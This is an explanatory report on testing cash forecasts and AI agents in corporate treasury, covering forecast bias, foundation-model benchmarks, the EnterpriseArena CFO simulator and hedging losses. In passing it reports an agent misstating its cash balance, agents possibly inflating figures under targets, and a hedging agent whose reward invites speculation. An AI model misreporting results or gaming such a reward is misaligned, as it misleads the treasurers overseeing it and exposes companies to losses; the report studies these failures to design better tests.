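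These savings look far too large to carry over to a real company. When the researchers changed the overdraft charge, the savings changed almost exactly in proportion, so nearly all the savings come from avoiding overdrafts. The main scenario charges 30%, which seems to mean 30% of the overdraft every day. If the charge were 30% a year, saving €2,034 a day would require the average overdraft to shrink by about €2.5 million, but the company's daily flows have a standard deviation of only about €96,000. At that annual rate, the same improvement in forecasting would save about €6 a day.

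The finding about safety margins is more believable and more useful. Savings grew roughly in proportion to gains in accuracy when the margin was thin, but levelled off when it was thick, and further accuracy then saved nothing more. A company that keeps plenty of spare cash may therefore have little reason to pay for a better model unless it also plans to hold less cash.

Salas-Molina and colleagues also made the test easier for the models by capping every extreme daily amount at five standard deviations, although extreme days are a large part of why companies keep a buffer. When they replaced 5% of the first company's days with random amounts, the saving under the most cautious policy fell from 64% to 8%.

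### Why the human forecast is not neutral

Most treasuries will judge a new model against their own staff's forecasts, and several studies from 2015 to 2018 suggest that these forecasts err in regular ways. *Analytical debiasing of corporate cash flow forecasts* (Blanc and Setzer, 2015) examined several years of forecasts from 34 legal entities of one multinational. Every division had a constant bias, like the Brenner treasurer's €2 million, and a bias that varied with the size of the forecast. Suppose an average of €9 million arrives when a manager forecasts €10 million, and €17 million when the forecast is €20 million. Head office can then replace each forecast with €1 million plus 80% of the manager's figure. Blanc and Setzer found that corrections of this kind improved accuracy significantly.

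Knöll (2018), in *The Goal of Forecasting*, suggests that some of the bias comes from managers' incentives. He studied 102,360 forecasts from 99 subsidiaries of a German multinational, covering 2008 to 2013. The subsidiaries had profit margin targets, and some paid managers bonuses linked to their results. A manager who is behind on his margin in November can hold back supplier invoices until January or bill customers early. He also has a reason to keep bad news out of his forecast.

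Knöll approximated each subsidiary's margin by using its invoices to calculate the ratio of money billed to money owed. He didn't know the real targets, so he estimated them from the previous three Decembers. He then tested what best explained managers' last revision before the actual figures came in. If managers cared only about accuracy, their revisions should follow the remaining forecast error. In his regression, the distance from the target had nearly five times as much weight as the error.

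That ratio may be misleading because Knöll measured the distance from the target after the last revision, so the revised forecast appears on both sides of the calculation. A forecast that jumps upward by chance will also be higher relative to the target, even if the manager never considered the target. Knöll, Setzer and Laubis, in *On Predictability of Revisioning in Corporate Cash Flow Forecasting*, describe the last revision as partly predictable from this distance, but the distance isn't known until the revision has been made, which is the same problem as testing Brenner's model on today's invoice list.

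Knöll and Simko (2017), in *Organizational Information improves Forecast Efficiency of Correction Techniques*, avoid this problem with a different test of the same company's data. They corrected managers' final forecasts, first using only the forecast and its last revision, then adding the distance from the target. Using the final forecast is fair here because it already exists when the correction is made. Including the target reduced the standard deviation of the remaining errors from 0.28 to 0.20, on a scale where each subsidiary's ratio runs from 0 to 1, although the average error was slightly better without it. According to a related chapter, allowing for such organizational pressures removed up to 60% of the correctable error in a month's forecasts. "Up to" presumably means the best month, and "correctable" excludes error that no correction could have fixed.

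The evidence that targets distort forecasts is reasonable but weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. It may also all come from one company. Knöll doesn't name the multinational, but its headquarters, size, and agricultural, health and materials divisions all fit Bayer, which Glaum and colleagues studied.

Beating the human forecast is a weak test if that forecast is consistently too high or too low, and training a model to copy it is worse. A model trained to reproduce the Brenner treasurer's forecasts could match her perfectly and still be €2 million too high every Friday. The model should learn from actual cash flows, and the treasurer should score its forecasts against them too. Targets will still have some effect on the data, because a supplier payment held back until January to meet a year-end target does leave the bank in January. If the company changes its bonus scheme, that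 pattern may disappear and the model will need retraining.

### Tests of newer models

Much of the recent interest is in time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. Their developers train them on huge amounts of data from many fields, and a company can then use them without training its own model.

The statistician Rob Hyndman is unimpressed by how sellers test time series foundation models. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), he accepts that the models make forecasts easier to produce, but he sees no proof yet that they are generally more accurate than well-tuned statistical methods. He advises companies to run a rolling-origin test on their own data, because public scores are unreliable. One reason is that the models may have been trained on the test data. He cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used across 22 foundation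 models, in which only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the models.

A backtest can overstate a model's accuracy even if the model has never seen the company's private bank records. For example, a model trained on other companies' sales through 2022 contains information about what the pandemic did in spring 2020, so a backtest over 2020 would overstate its accuracy. The treasurer should count only the weeks after the developer's training data ends, which for a recent model may leave very few.

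The gains over simple methods can be small even in published tests. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) includes results on NN5, a standard dataset of daily cash machine withdrawals. With the plain naive forecast's error set to 1, a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, has an error of 0.46 at one of the horizons tested. A light mixture of statistical methods has an error of 0.37, and Chronos 0.34. Most of Chronos's improvement over the plain naive forecast therefore comes from accounting for the day of the week, which a comparison with that forecast alone would not show. On a monthly dataset, the statistical mixture beat both Chronos and TimesFM at the same stage of the test.

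*Generative AI Models for Cash Forecasting*, an undated article by Barakat, Kaissari and Runavot of Kyriba, tests several models on 172 daily treasury series at horizons of 30, 60 and 90 days. A version of Chronos with extra training on treasury data did best where cash flows had strong seasonal patterns, and one of Kyriba's own models did best where the patterns were weak. No model did well where there was no seasonal pattern. The article's conclusion ranks Kyriba's models first on strongly seasonal series, which contradicts its results. The retrained Chronos was also better at predicting the size of peaks than their exact timing, which matters because a treasurer who expects €9 million of wages to go out but has the wrong day can still end up overdrawn.

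Other developers build their forecasts from predictions of individual payments. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) uses 47 million business bank transactions at the lender Slope. For each customer or supplier, its model estimates the probability that the next payment will fall on each day up to 200 days ahead, and the probability that no further payment will come. It improved one-day timing accuracy by 93% over the method Slope was using. That gain is relative, so the figure alone could mean a rise from 20% to 39% or from 45% to 87%.

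Wu and Huang built the model to decide on loans, but a treasurer could use this kind of output to estimate a quantile of total cash. If customers tend to pay late together, as they might in a recession, adding up the payments as if they were independent would make the forecast range much too narrow.

*Financial Management System for SMEs* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) shows how much the data can matter. With six months of history and a six-month horizon, the paper's system, which serves freelancers through a budgeting app, had an average percentage error of 9.4%. With one month of history and eleven months to forecast, its error was 12%, while that of the widely used tool Prophet was 159%. But this test used cash flows from 1,000 simulated users, and the researchers had written the simulator. When they used 297 real invoices from the app to predict which customers would pay late, their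 best methods reached a balanced accuracy of 56%, where guessing gives 50%. On two larger public sets of invoices, the best methods reached about 70%.

The most relevant result from a working treasury is self-reported. In NeuGroup's *Working Cash Flow Forecast Magic With Data Wizards and ML Models* (2025), a manager at a very large, unnamed company describes replacing the monthly forecasts of about 180 people with machine-learning models trained on five years of bank statements. She reports roughly 25% better accuracy and about 3,000 hours saved a year. Over 12 to 18 months, forecasts differed from the actual figures by less than 10% on average across 14 currencies. The project took five years, and staff still adjust the models every month. For instance, they add a planned acquisition and later remove it so that the model doesn't forecast another one the next year.

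The company compared the old and new forecasts for months before it told people to stop submitting theirs, so the improvement is probably real. But it built the models to hedge currencies a year or more ahead, and the manager said their forecasts for periods as short as a month might be less accurate. The models may therefore be less useful for decisions that depend on short-term forecasts, such as whether to borrow before Friday.

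## Testing AI agents on funding and payment decisions

Even with a good forecast, someone at Ferncliff has to decide whether to draw the loan, how much to draw, and which payments can wait if money comes in late. Two experiments, neither in a real treasury, have tested language models on decisions like these. One used three short questions, and the other had models run a company through eleven simulated years.

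### Three questions for a bank's cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai, whose five levels of autonomy appear in the first section, asked OpenAI's o3 to act as a bank's cash manager. o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps before answering, and it had no special training in payments. Each scenario was a short paragraph with invented numbers. The researchers ran each one ten times, in a new chat each time so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

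In the first scenario, the bank has $10 to spend and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment might come up in the next period. o3 held back both small payments in all ten runs. A company treasurer faces much the same choice when deciding whether to delay paying two suppliers in case a large tax bill arrives tomorrow.

Aldasoro and Desai then varied the question by replacing "urgent" with other terms, multiplying the amounts by up to a billion, and stating the probability of the urgent payment, from 50% down to 0.1%. o3 still held the payments back in all ten runs at every probability down to 0.5%, in nine runs at 0.25%, and in seven at 0.1%.

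That is very consistent, but whether it is correct depends on what the delays cost, and the prompt gave no costs. Suppose delaying a small payment costs *d* per dollar and delaying the urgent one costs *c* per dollar. Holding back the two small payments costs 2*d*. Paying them costs nothing unless the urgent payment comes up, which has probability *p*. The bank then has only $8 and must delay the whole $10, at a cost of 10*c*. Holding back is therefore cheaper only if

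10*pc* > 2*d*

At a probability of 50%, the urgent payment only has to be 0.4 times as costly to delay, per dollar, as the small ones. At 0.5% it has to be more than 40 times as costly, and at 0.1% more than 200 times. (This calculation is this report's own. It assumes that the bank gets no new money before the urgent payment is due, can't borrow the missing $2, and can't pay part of the $10.)

A ratio of 40 is plausible, because paying wages late could easily do 40 times as much damage per dollar as paying a supplier a day late. But if the ratio were 5, holding back at 0.5% would cost eight times as much, on average, as paying. o3 had no information about which ratio applied, and its printed answer didn't mention this uncertainty.

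The second scenario is a little harder. The bank has $10, with a $1 payment and a $2 payment waiting. There is a 90% chance that $2 will arrive in the first period and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. o3 made the $1 payment and held the $2 payment in nine out of ten runs, and held both in the other run.

| Paid in the first period | Cash left if the $2 arrives | Cash left if it doesn't |
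|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12 | $10 |
| $1 | $11 | $9 |
| $2 | $10 | $8 |
| Both | $9 | $7 |

Aldasoro and Desai describe o3's usual answer, paying only the $1, as not fully optimal, which is too lenient. Whether the bank pays the $1 or the $2, it can make the urgent payment only if the incoming $2 arrives, so paying the $2 settles twice as much for the same risk. Under the same assumptions as before, and with equal delay costs per dollar for the two small payments, paying only the $1 is never the best choice. o3 explained that it wanted to preserve as much liquidity as possible, but that is a reason to make neither payment.

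### A sensible answer with the wrong probability

In the third scenario, the bank decides how much money to set aside before the day begins, at a cost of 1.5%. This resembles a treasurer deciding how much of a credit line to draw.

- In period 1, a $5 payment is waiting. Delaying it costs 1%. There is a 99% chance that $5 will arrive.
- In period 2, there is a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment. Delaying it costs 1.5%. There is again a 99% chance that $5 will arrive.
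- In period 3, the bank must make any payment still waiting, and must borrow whatever it lacks at a rate above 1.5%.

o3 set aside $5 in eight runs out of ten and more in the other two. A bank that starts with $5 spends it all on the first payment, so it needs both inflows to have $10 for the urgent payment. If the inflows are independent and arrive in time for the bank to use them, the probability of falling short is

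0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) = 0.0179, or about 1.8%

The published summary of o3's reasoning gives 0.00045, which is about 40 times too low. The text around that number refers to both inflows failing, but one failure is enough to leave the bank short. The number would be wrong even if both had to fail, because the chance that both fail and the urgent payment comes up is 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.00009. The printed number is exactly five times that, perhaps because a $5 amount was included in the multiplication by mistake.

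Even so, $5 is probably the right answer. Setting aside $10 would cost an extra 7.5 cents, and would be worthwhile only if borrowing in period 3 cost more than about 81%. Starting with nothing would also be more expensive, because the bank would nearly always have to delay a payment and then borrow. (These calculations too are this report's own. They treat every percentage as a single charge on the amount and assume that payments can't be split.)

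A reviewer who checked only the answer would have passed o3 on this question, but the mistake could matter on a different day. If each inflow had a 90% chance of arriving, the probability of a shortfall would be about 17%, and setting aside $10 would be cheaper whenever last-minute borrowing cost more than about 6%. A system that underestimates the risk by a factor of 40 could easily still set aside only $5. Reviewers therefore need to check the probability as well as the recommendation, ideally by recalculating it with ordinary code. o3 also printed only a summary of its reasoning, so its actual calculation might have been better or worse.

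Aldasoro and Desai also suggest that consistency drops slightly as the scenarios get harder, from 10 of 10 runs to 9 and then 8. With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance. They report that the newer GPT-5 gave consistent results on the key scenarios, but give no figures for it.

In a final test, ChatGPT's agent mode filled in an online form of multiple-choice questions about cash management. It had permission to submit the form but not to move money. Some questions described suspicious requests, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human review of these requests. This is encouraging, but the form listed "verify" and "flag" as options, which makes them much easier to think of.

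Aldasoro and Desai are more cautious in the journal version of the paper than in the first version. They conclude that general-purpose models may assist with routine decisions and could lead to systems that automate bounded tasks. In a policy brief on the same experiments, they recommend starting with low-risk work, such as queues of non-urgent payments, and keeping people closely involved.

### Running a lender for eleven years

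A treasurer's decisions also affect one another. If she borrows money in March, she may have to repay it in June, and ignoring a warning in April may leave her with fewer options in May. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, built a simulator called EnterpriseArena to test how language models handle such linked decisions. A model acts as chief financial officer of a consumer lending company for up to 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

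The model can't see the company's full finances. It has four tools, which it can use up to 20 times a month in total:

- check the current bank balance
- read past company records
- look up past market and economic data
- project future cash, using assumptions that the model supplies.

The agent must then choose one action for the month. It can close the books to get accurate, up-to-date accounts, ask investors for equity, ask lenders for debt, or do nothing. Closing the books therefore means giving up the chance to raise money that month.

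Funding requests can fail, and a successful one brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later. Each successful sale of equity cuts the chance of the next one by a quarter, and lenders become less willing as debt grows. A model that waits until cash is nearly gone will usually be too late.

Han and colleagues tested eleven models and averaged the results over five runs. Only 16% of the runs lasted all 132 months, and five of the models never survived. Two finance professionals tried the same simulation, and both survived.

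| | Runs survived | Average months | Months spent closing the books | Average money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 100% | 131 | 94% | $207m |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 28% | $92m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | 10% | $62m |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | 10% | $73m |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 0% | $26m |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 | 26% | $31m |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 1% | $2m |

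Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened. The professionals had built up more than $150 million during the good years, while most models had stayed close to their starting cash. Both professionals closed the books almost every month, but otherwise they seem to have played quite differently. The reported average and spread imply that one borrowed about $152 million and the other nothing.

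### How two of the models went bankrupt

Han and colleagues describe one failed run by GPT-5.4 and one by Qwen3.5-397B. They failed in different ways, although neither raised money in time.

GPT-5.4 began with a good analysis of the accounts, finding that the company had earned only $170,000 from operations over the past year while lending had used $52.1 million. It then ran a cash projection on the tool's default assumptions, and the projection showed cash rising from $15 million to $30.6 million. Because of this result, it set aside its first analysis and never returned to it.

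For the next 26 months GPT-5.4 passed every time, and in 15 of those months it used no tools. Cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24, fell to $1.9 million by month 34, and recovered to about $15 million by month 52 before falling again. In month 58 the company had $550,000 left, but GPT-5.4 wrote that cash was "healthy at $6.3M", the previous month's balance. The company went bankrupt a month later.

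The simulator's design probably contributed to this. It clears the model's conversation history at the end of every month, so the model carries forward only the notes it has saved. A real company could avoid this particular mistake by having ordinary software show the model the current balance before every decision. But the simulator also let the model check the balance, and doing so every month for 132 months would have reduced its final score by only $660,000.

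Qwen3.5-397B used its tools heavily. It repeatedly ran cash projections that assumed the loan book would grow, first by 0.89% or 2% a month and later by 3%. Meanwhile, the actual loan book shrank from $29.3 million to $27.5 million over a few months. None of the three monthly actions lets the model set the growth rate, so its "3% growth strategy" changed only its projections. It didn't read the company's records or close the books. It finally asked for money in month 33, with $261,000 left and a wait of at least a month. The company went bankrupt before the money arrived.

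If the person or system that recommends a loan also picks the assumptions for the forecast, running the forecast ten more times adds no evidence for the recommendation. Someone has to compare last month's projection with what happened, as in a backtest. If the forecast keeps missing, the treasury should block the next recommendation until someone explains why.

### How much weight the results can bear

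Five runs per model is a small sample. GPT-5.4 survived none of its five, but a model that survives half the time would also fail all five in about one set out of 32, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 can never survive. Han and colleagues emphasise that the small Qwen3.5-9B survived four runs, while a model from the same family with over forty times as many parameters survived one. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in five. The finding might be real, but it is too weak to justify choosing a small model for a treasury.

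Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% survival rate can't come from five runs, since five runs can only give multiples of 20%. Its average score and spread are consistent with two runs, one of which survived. The other ten models survived in 8 of 50 runs, or exactly 16%, so the headline 16% may exclude Gemini. Including two Gemini runs would raise it only slightly, to 9 of 52, or 17%.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The two professionals had more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience, the same as the two experts who checked the simulator's results over its full course. If they were the same people and did the checking first, they may have known a downturn was coming when they built up cash in the early months.

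More seriously, Han and colleagues don't report results for a fixed rule, such as "ask for equity whenever cash is below $60 million, and otherwise close the books", so we can't easily tell whether the simulation requires much skill. If such a rule survives 90% of the time, most of these models are failing at an easy task, and a company could use the rule instead. If the rule also fails, the task is hard and the models look less bad. Qwen3.5-9B asked for money in 13.5% of months and got it only about a quarter of the time it asked, so its main advantage could have been that it kept asking.

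The simulated company also differs from Ferncliff because it is a lender, so its growth uses up cash directly, and it has no credit line to draw on overnight. Most treasurers wouldn't sell shares to cover a cash shortage, and unlike the agent, they can check the bank balance every morning without losing points. The simulation is more like managing a start-up's finances than covering a shortfall on Thursday.

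### Later runs with written procedures

A later version of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* covers 23 models and four agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and memory). The survival rate barely changed, at 15.4% of runs. The paper traces the failures to what agents observed, when they acted and how much money they raised.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, used EnterpriseArena to test whether written procedures help agents, with 50 runs per setup. The researchers, most of them at Google, represent a procedure as a map of steps. Each link between two steps can carry a condition, advice and a warning. For instance, the link from a cash forecast to a funding request could carry advice to request funding early when the forecast falls below a safety buffer, and a warning not to make a second request while the first is pending. Before each decision, a language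 model reads the relevant part of the map and turns it into advice for the agent.

| Model | Survived without the procedure | Survived with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 34% |

Only Gemini's gain is too large to attribute to chance. The other two results are in the same direction, but with 50 runs each, a 14-point difference could be due to chance.

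Companies tended to survive when the model asked for money before they needed it. Without the procedure, Gemini 3.5 Flash used its tools about 19 times a month and raised nothing. With it, the model used them about 13 times a month and raised an average of $9.4 million. Also without the procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived 44% of its runs while using tools only about once every eight months. More analysis therefore isn't a good sign in itself, and the length of a report gives a treasurer little reason to trust the recommendation it accompanies.

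Lu and colleagues also let a language model revise the procedure after failed runs. They started from almost nothing, and after ten rounds the agent survived 17 of 20 test runs (85%) with the resulting procedure and none without a procedure. They chose this version using separate validation runs and reported its result, even though another version had reached 95% on the test. Brenner's treasurer takes the same precaution when she chooses between forecasting models.

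The test runs had the same three crises in the same months as the training runs, so the procedure may be fitted to that schedule, which a real company's cash crises won't follow. In a separate test of long conversations, a procedure written by hand cut the success rate from 87.5% to 58.9%, so a company that gives an agent its treasury manual should test the agent both with and without it.

The two sets of EnterpriseArena results aren't directly comparable. Lu and colleagues describe crises that cut loan repayment rates to 60% and then 40%, while Han and colleagues describe a collection rate that never falls below 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparent fall from 50% to 6% may therefore be partly due to a harsher simulator, and partly due to the small sample behind the 50% figure, which comes from only two runs.

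### Other simulated businesses

Several research groups published longer business simulations in 2026. These are further from treasury work because the models also set prices, buy stock or negotiate, but they fill some of the gaps in EnterpriseArena.

*Business Arena* (2026) compares AI models with a strategy prepared by experts, a comparison that Han and colleagues don't report. Fifteen models each ran a simulated business ten times, starting with $80,000, and 51% of the runs lost money. Only four models kept their starting capital in every run. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished with $188,488 on average. The experts' strategy, which used only information that the models could also see, finished with $436,195. The experts may have understood the simulation better than any newcomer could, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But it suggests that a company should try its own best rules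 before it pays for an agent.

The same model can get very different results from one run to the next. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on running a simulated online shop where identical actions always lead to identical results, so any difference between two runs of one model comes from the model. Qwen3.7-Max finished one simulated year with $6,290 and another with $358,790. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on average, but some strong models went bankrupt. Because a treasurer gets only one run, an average over runs is of limited use to them.

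*CEO Arena* (2026) compares eight models with a chief executive that follows fixed rules and with a company that takes no action. Both comparisons would be useful in a treasury test. Doing nothing is often reasonable in treasury, and an agent that can't do better only adds cost.

The EnterpriseArena results above are from weaker models than the best of late 2026. *CoffeeBench* (2026), by Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, tests newer ones. Each model runs a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days, trading with five other companies that a different model controls. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the highest profit, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. Newer models would quite possibly do better in EnterpriseArena too, but profit over 90 days is weak evidence of whether a model would raise cash a year before a downturn.

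CoffeeBench also tests whether agents inflate their figures when they have performance targets. A treasury should test for this if the agent that makes funding decisions also writes the report on how well those decisions worked.

### A test with known answers

A treasurer can write a better version of o3's first question in an afternoon, because she knows what delays cost her company. Suppose Ferncliff has $10 million available and owes two suppliers $1 million each. Paying both a day late costs 0.05%, or $1,000 in total. A $10 million tax bill may arrive tomorrow, and paying it a day late costs 0.5%, or $50,000.

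| Chance of the tax bill | Expected cost of paying suppliers today | Cost of making them wait | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | $1,000 | Wait |
| 5% | $2,500 | $1,000 | Wait |
| 1% | $500 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 0.5% | $250 | $1,000 | Pay |

The right answer changes at 2%, so a system that holds the payments back in all four rows is consistent but wrong in two of them.

She can then change the correct answer by adding that Ferncliff can borrow the missing $2 million overnight at 6% a year. The loan would cost about $330, less than the $1,000 for paying the suppliers late, so Ferncliff should pay them today in every row. A system that still recommends waiting has failed to account for the credit line. She should also require the system to state its probabilities and costs as separate numbers, so that ordinary code can check them against the table.

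She needs many different questions, since repeating one question mostly measures consistency. To be reasonably confident that a system gets fewer than 1% of such decisions wrong, she would need it to answer about 300 varied questions without a mistake. Code can generate the questions by changing the amounts, dates and costs, and can also work out the right answers.

But if code can work out the right answers, Ferncliff may need a language model only to find the amount and due date in the tax office's letter, not to make this decision.

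## Testing hedging recommendations

If Ferncliff borrows $5 million it doesn't need, it loses a few thousand dollars in interest. A bad hedge can cost far more, because the contract may run for months or years and the company can't always get out of it cheaply. In 1993 and 2008, losses on contracts that companies had described as hedges left one large group effectively bankrupt and pushed two others to combine with competitors.

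### From exposure to contract

Corvo, a fourth invented company, makes cork flooring in Portugal and expects American retailers to pay it $50 million in six months. Its costs are in euros, so it loses money if the dollar falls. A hedging recommendation has to settle five things, and each depends on the ones above it.

| Step | Corvo's choice | What the policy fixes | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
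| Exposure | $50 million of receipts | Which kinds of sales count | How much will arrive, and when |
| Hedge ratio | 80% | A band of 50% to 80% | Where in the band to be |
| Instrument | Forward contract | A list of permitted contracts | Whether the sales are certain enough for a forward |
| Maturity | Six months | The longest contract allowed | What to do if customers often pay late |
| Counterparty | One of four banks | Approved banks and a limit for each | Very little; the best price within the limits usually wins |

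Ordinary code can check most of the last two rows, but the choice of instrument is harder to check. Unlike a forward, an option to sell dollars costs money upfront, but Corvo can let it lapse if the sales fall through.

Estimating the exposure is the hardest step, and head office often depends on other people for it. The company Knöll studied used its subsidiaries' forecasts for currency hedging, so any bias in them from margin targets would have affected the size of the hedges.

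### When less money arrives

Corvo's system recommends selling forward $40 million of the $50 million, or 80%. For simplicity, this example assumes the forward rate equals today's rate and states all amounts in dollars at that rate.

Only $30 million arrives. Corvo delivers it to the bank under the contract but still owes $10 million, so it is over-hedged by that amount. If the dollar has risen 8%, Corvo must buy the missing $10 million for 8% more than the bank will pay for it, and it loses $0.8 million.

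If the dollar has fallen 8% instead, Corvo buys the missing $10 million cheaply and makes $0.8 million. In both cases, the recommendation was the same, the forecast was just as wrong, and Corvo had an accidental $10 million bet against the dollar. A reviewer who scored hedges by their results would praise or blame the system depending on which way the dollar moved.

A better test is whether hedging $40 million was sensible given what the system knew at the time. If a backtest shows that receipts come in 40% below forecast one season in five, a plain forward for 80% of the forecast was too much. If a shortfall that large hasn't happened in twenty years, the recommendation may have been reasonable and the loss bad luck.

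Over-hedging is especially dangerous if sales tend to fall when the dollar rises. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes:

| | Receipts without a hedge | Result of selling $40m forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers pay $50m, dollar falls 8% | $46.0m | +$3.2m | $49.2m |
| Retailers pay $30m, dollar rises 8% | $32.4m | −$3.2m | $29.2m |

The hedge has widened the gap between the good and bad outcomes from $13.6 million to $20 million. This could happen in a global recession. In late 2008, the dollar rose sharply against the Brazilian real while demand for some of Brazil's exports fell.

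### How a hedging agent can drift into speculation

A company reduces risk when it picks a contract that makes its total result, sales and hedge together, depend less on the exchange rate. If it picks a contract because it expects the dollar to move, it is taking a view on prices. The two contracts can look identical, and even a careful policy still allows some room to take a view. Corvo's band lets the system sell anything from $25 million to $40 million. If the system sells the maximum whenever it forecasts a fall in the dollar and the minimum whenever it forecasts a rise, the $15 million difference is a bet on the exchange rate that the policy permits.

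Suppose Corvo rewards an AI agent for gains on its forward contracts. If the agent sells *h* dollars at the forward rate *F*, and the rate on the final day is *S*, its reward is

*h* × (*F* − *S*)

This formula doesn't depend on how many dollars Corvo will receive. An agent does best by selling as many dollars as it can if it forecasts that the dollar will end even slightly below *F*, and as few as it can if it forecasts the opposite. An agent trained on years when the dollar mostly fell will learn to sell the maximum. Without a hard limit at 100% of the exposure, it has no incentive to stop there.

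Now include the sales. If *Q* dollars arrive, the currency gain or loss on the sales and the hedge together is

(*Q* − *h*) × (*S* − *F*)

This is zero when *h* equals *Q*, whatever the dollar does. If Corvo penalises an agent for the size of this number, whether positive or negative, the agent should try to match the hedge to the receipts.

A reward for monthly gains also favours selling options. The seller collects a fee every month and occasionally suffers a huge loss, so if the training data doesn't include one of those losses, selling options appears to make a profit without risk. A language model told to "reduce the cost of hedging" could also favour selling options, because contracts that contain a sold option usually offer a better exchange rate.

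### What to test

Corvo can run the system on thousands of simulated exchange-rate paths, plus some real ones. Suppose the dollar's six-month moves have a standard deviation of 7%, and receipts vary around $50 million with a standard deviation of $10 million, independently of the dollar. The standard deviation of Corvo's currency gain or loss, in millions of dollars, is then

7% × √((50 − *h*)² + 10²)

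| Sold forward | If exactly $50m arrives | If receipts vary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.50m | $3.57m |
| $25m | $1.75m | $1.88m |
| $40m | $0.70m | $0.99m |
| $50m | $0.00m | $0.70m |
| $65m | $1.05m | $1.26m |

A fixed rule of selling 80% removes about 72% of the risk without any AI. A better ratio could remove at most another $0.29 million, and reducing the risk below $0.70 million would require a better forecast of receipts. The fixed-ratio policy is therefore the most important benchmark. An agent that reports large profits relative to that policy has probably been betting on the dollar.

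Frequent changes also cost money. If each trade costs 0.05% of its size, selling $40 million once costs $20,000. An agent that then adjusts the hedge by $5 million every week for 26 weeks trades another $130 million and spends another $65,000.

Corvo should then test the system with forecasts that turn out wrong. Receipts could be 40% below forecast, arrive three months late, or fall just as the dollar rises. When a retailer cancels, a good system reports the over-hedge straight away, even if the spare contract is making money.

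The remaining test checks whether Corvo could meet the hedge's cash demands. Futures exchanges and some banks require a company to pay in cash as its contract loses value, a demand known as a margin call. If the dollar rises 8% in the second month, Corvo's contract is down $3.2 million, and it might have to pay that amount four months before the retailers pay, even if the dollar later returns to where it started and the hedge ends up costing nothing. The test therefore has to record the largest cash demand along each path and compare it with the cash and credit Corvo would have that week.

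### Metallgesellschaft and the cash to keep going

The German industrial group Metallgesellschaft had an oil business in New York, MGRM, which promised customers fuel at fixed prices for up to ten years. This exposed MGRM to large losses if oil prices rose. Hedges that long were scarce, so it bought short-term futures and swaps for the same number of barrels and replaced them as they expired. Wahrenburg reports in *Hedging Oil Price Risk* that MGRM's promised deliveries grew from 43 million barrels in December 1992 to 154 million in September 1993.

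Then oil prices fell, which made the fixed-price contracts more valuable. But MGRM would collect that gain over many years, and it needed cash for its short-term hedges much sooner. A fall of $1 a barrel on 154 million barrels comes to $154 million. Losses on derivatives (contracts such as futures and swaps) reached $1.25 billion in 1993, including more than $800 million in the last quarter. In December, MGRM's counterparties refused to extend its swaps, and the New York exchange withdrew MGRM's permission to hold such a large position. Only a rescue by a group of banks kept the parent company out of formal bankruptcy.

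MGRM's written policy banned speculative trading, but economists disagreed about whether the company had speculated. Culp and Miller thought that hedging barrel for barrel was sound and that the supervisory board and banks hadn't understood it. Others, including Mello and Parsons (1995) in *Maturity Structure of a Hedge Matters*, thought the hedge was far too big.

Wahrenburg attributes the disagreement to the two sides measuring risk over different periods. If the price of oil for delivery in several years moves by only 33 cents when the short-term price moves by a dollar, the safest hedge for the next few weeks is about a third of a barrel of short-term futures for each barrel promised. He estimates a ratio of about that size for short horizons, but finds that the barrel-for-barrel hedge worked very well over the full life of the contracts. Choosing between crude, heating oil and gasoline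 futures, as MGRM's traders could, might have made the full-size hedge safer in the short run too. None of this is conclusive, because his model leaves out the customers' rights to cancel early.

However the dispute is settled, a company should test a hedge over the longest period for which it can fund the losses, because a hedge that works over ten years won't help if the company runs out of cash in the first year. MGRM also made Corvo's mistake on a small scale by buying hedges when it offered contracts, some of which customers never confirmed.

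### Aracruz, Sadia and the hidden size of a position

Aracruz, a Brazilian pulp maker, earned over 95% of its revenue from exports, so it had good reason to sell dollars forward. In 2008 it did so with a contract called a target forward. Under such a contract, a company sells a fixed amount of dollars each month at an agreed rate if the dollar is below that rate, and twice as much if the dollar is above it. The contract ends early once the company's gains reach a limit, but its losses are unlimited.

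Vervloet and Garcia, in *Incentivo Perverso das Reservas Internacionais*, calculated the results of a contract on terms that a large international bank was offering in early 2008. Each month, the company would sell $10 million at 1.80 reais to the dollar, or $20 million if the dollar was above that rate. A contract that began in February 2008 would have ended in July with a gain of 6 million reais. Renewing it on the same terms would have lost the company about 72 million reais by the following May. (The paper gives 355 million because it adds up the running totals instead of the monthly losses.) If the company received $10 million a month from exports, the rising value of that income in reais would have covered about half of the loss. The rest, from the additional $10 million in monthly sales, would have been uncovered.

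An agent rewarded for hedging gains would have had a perfect record from March to August 2008. Forecasters surveyed by Brazil's central bank expected the dollar to end 2008 at around 1.60 reais, but it ended at 2.34.

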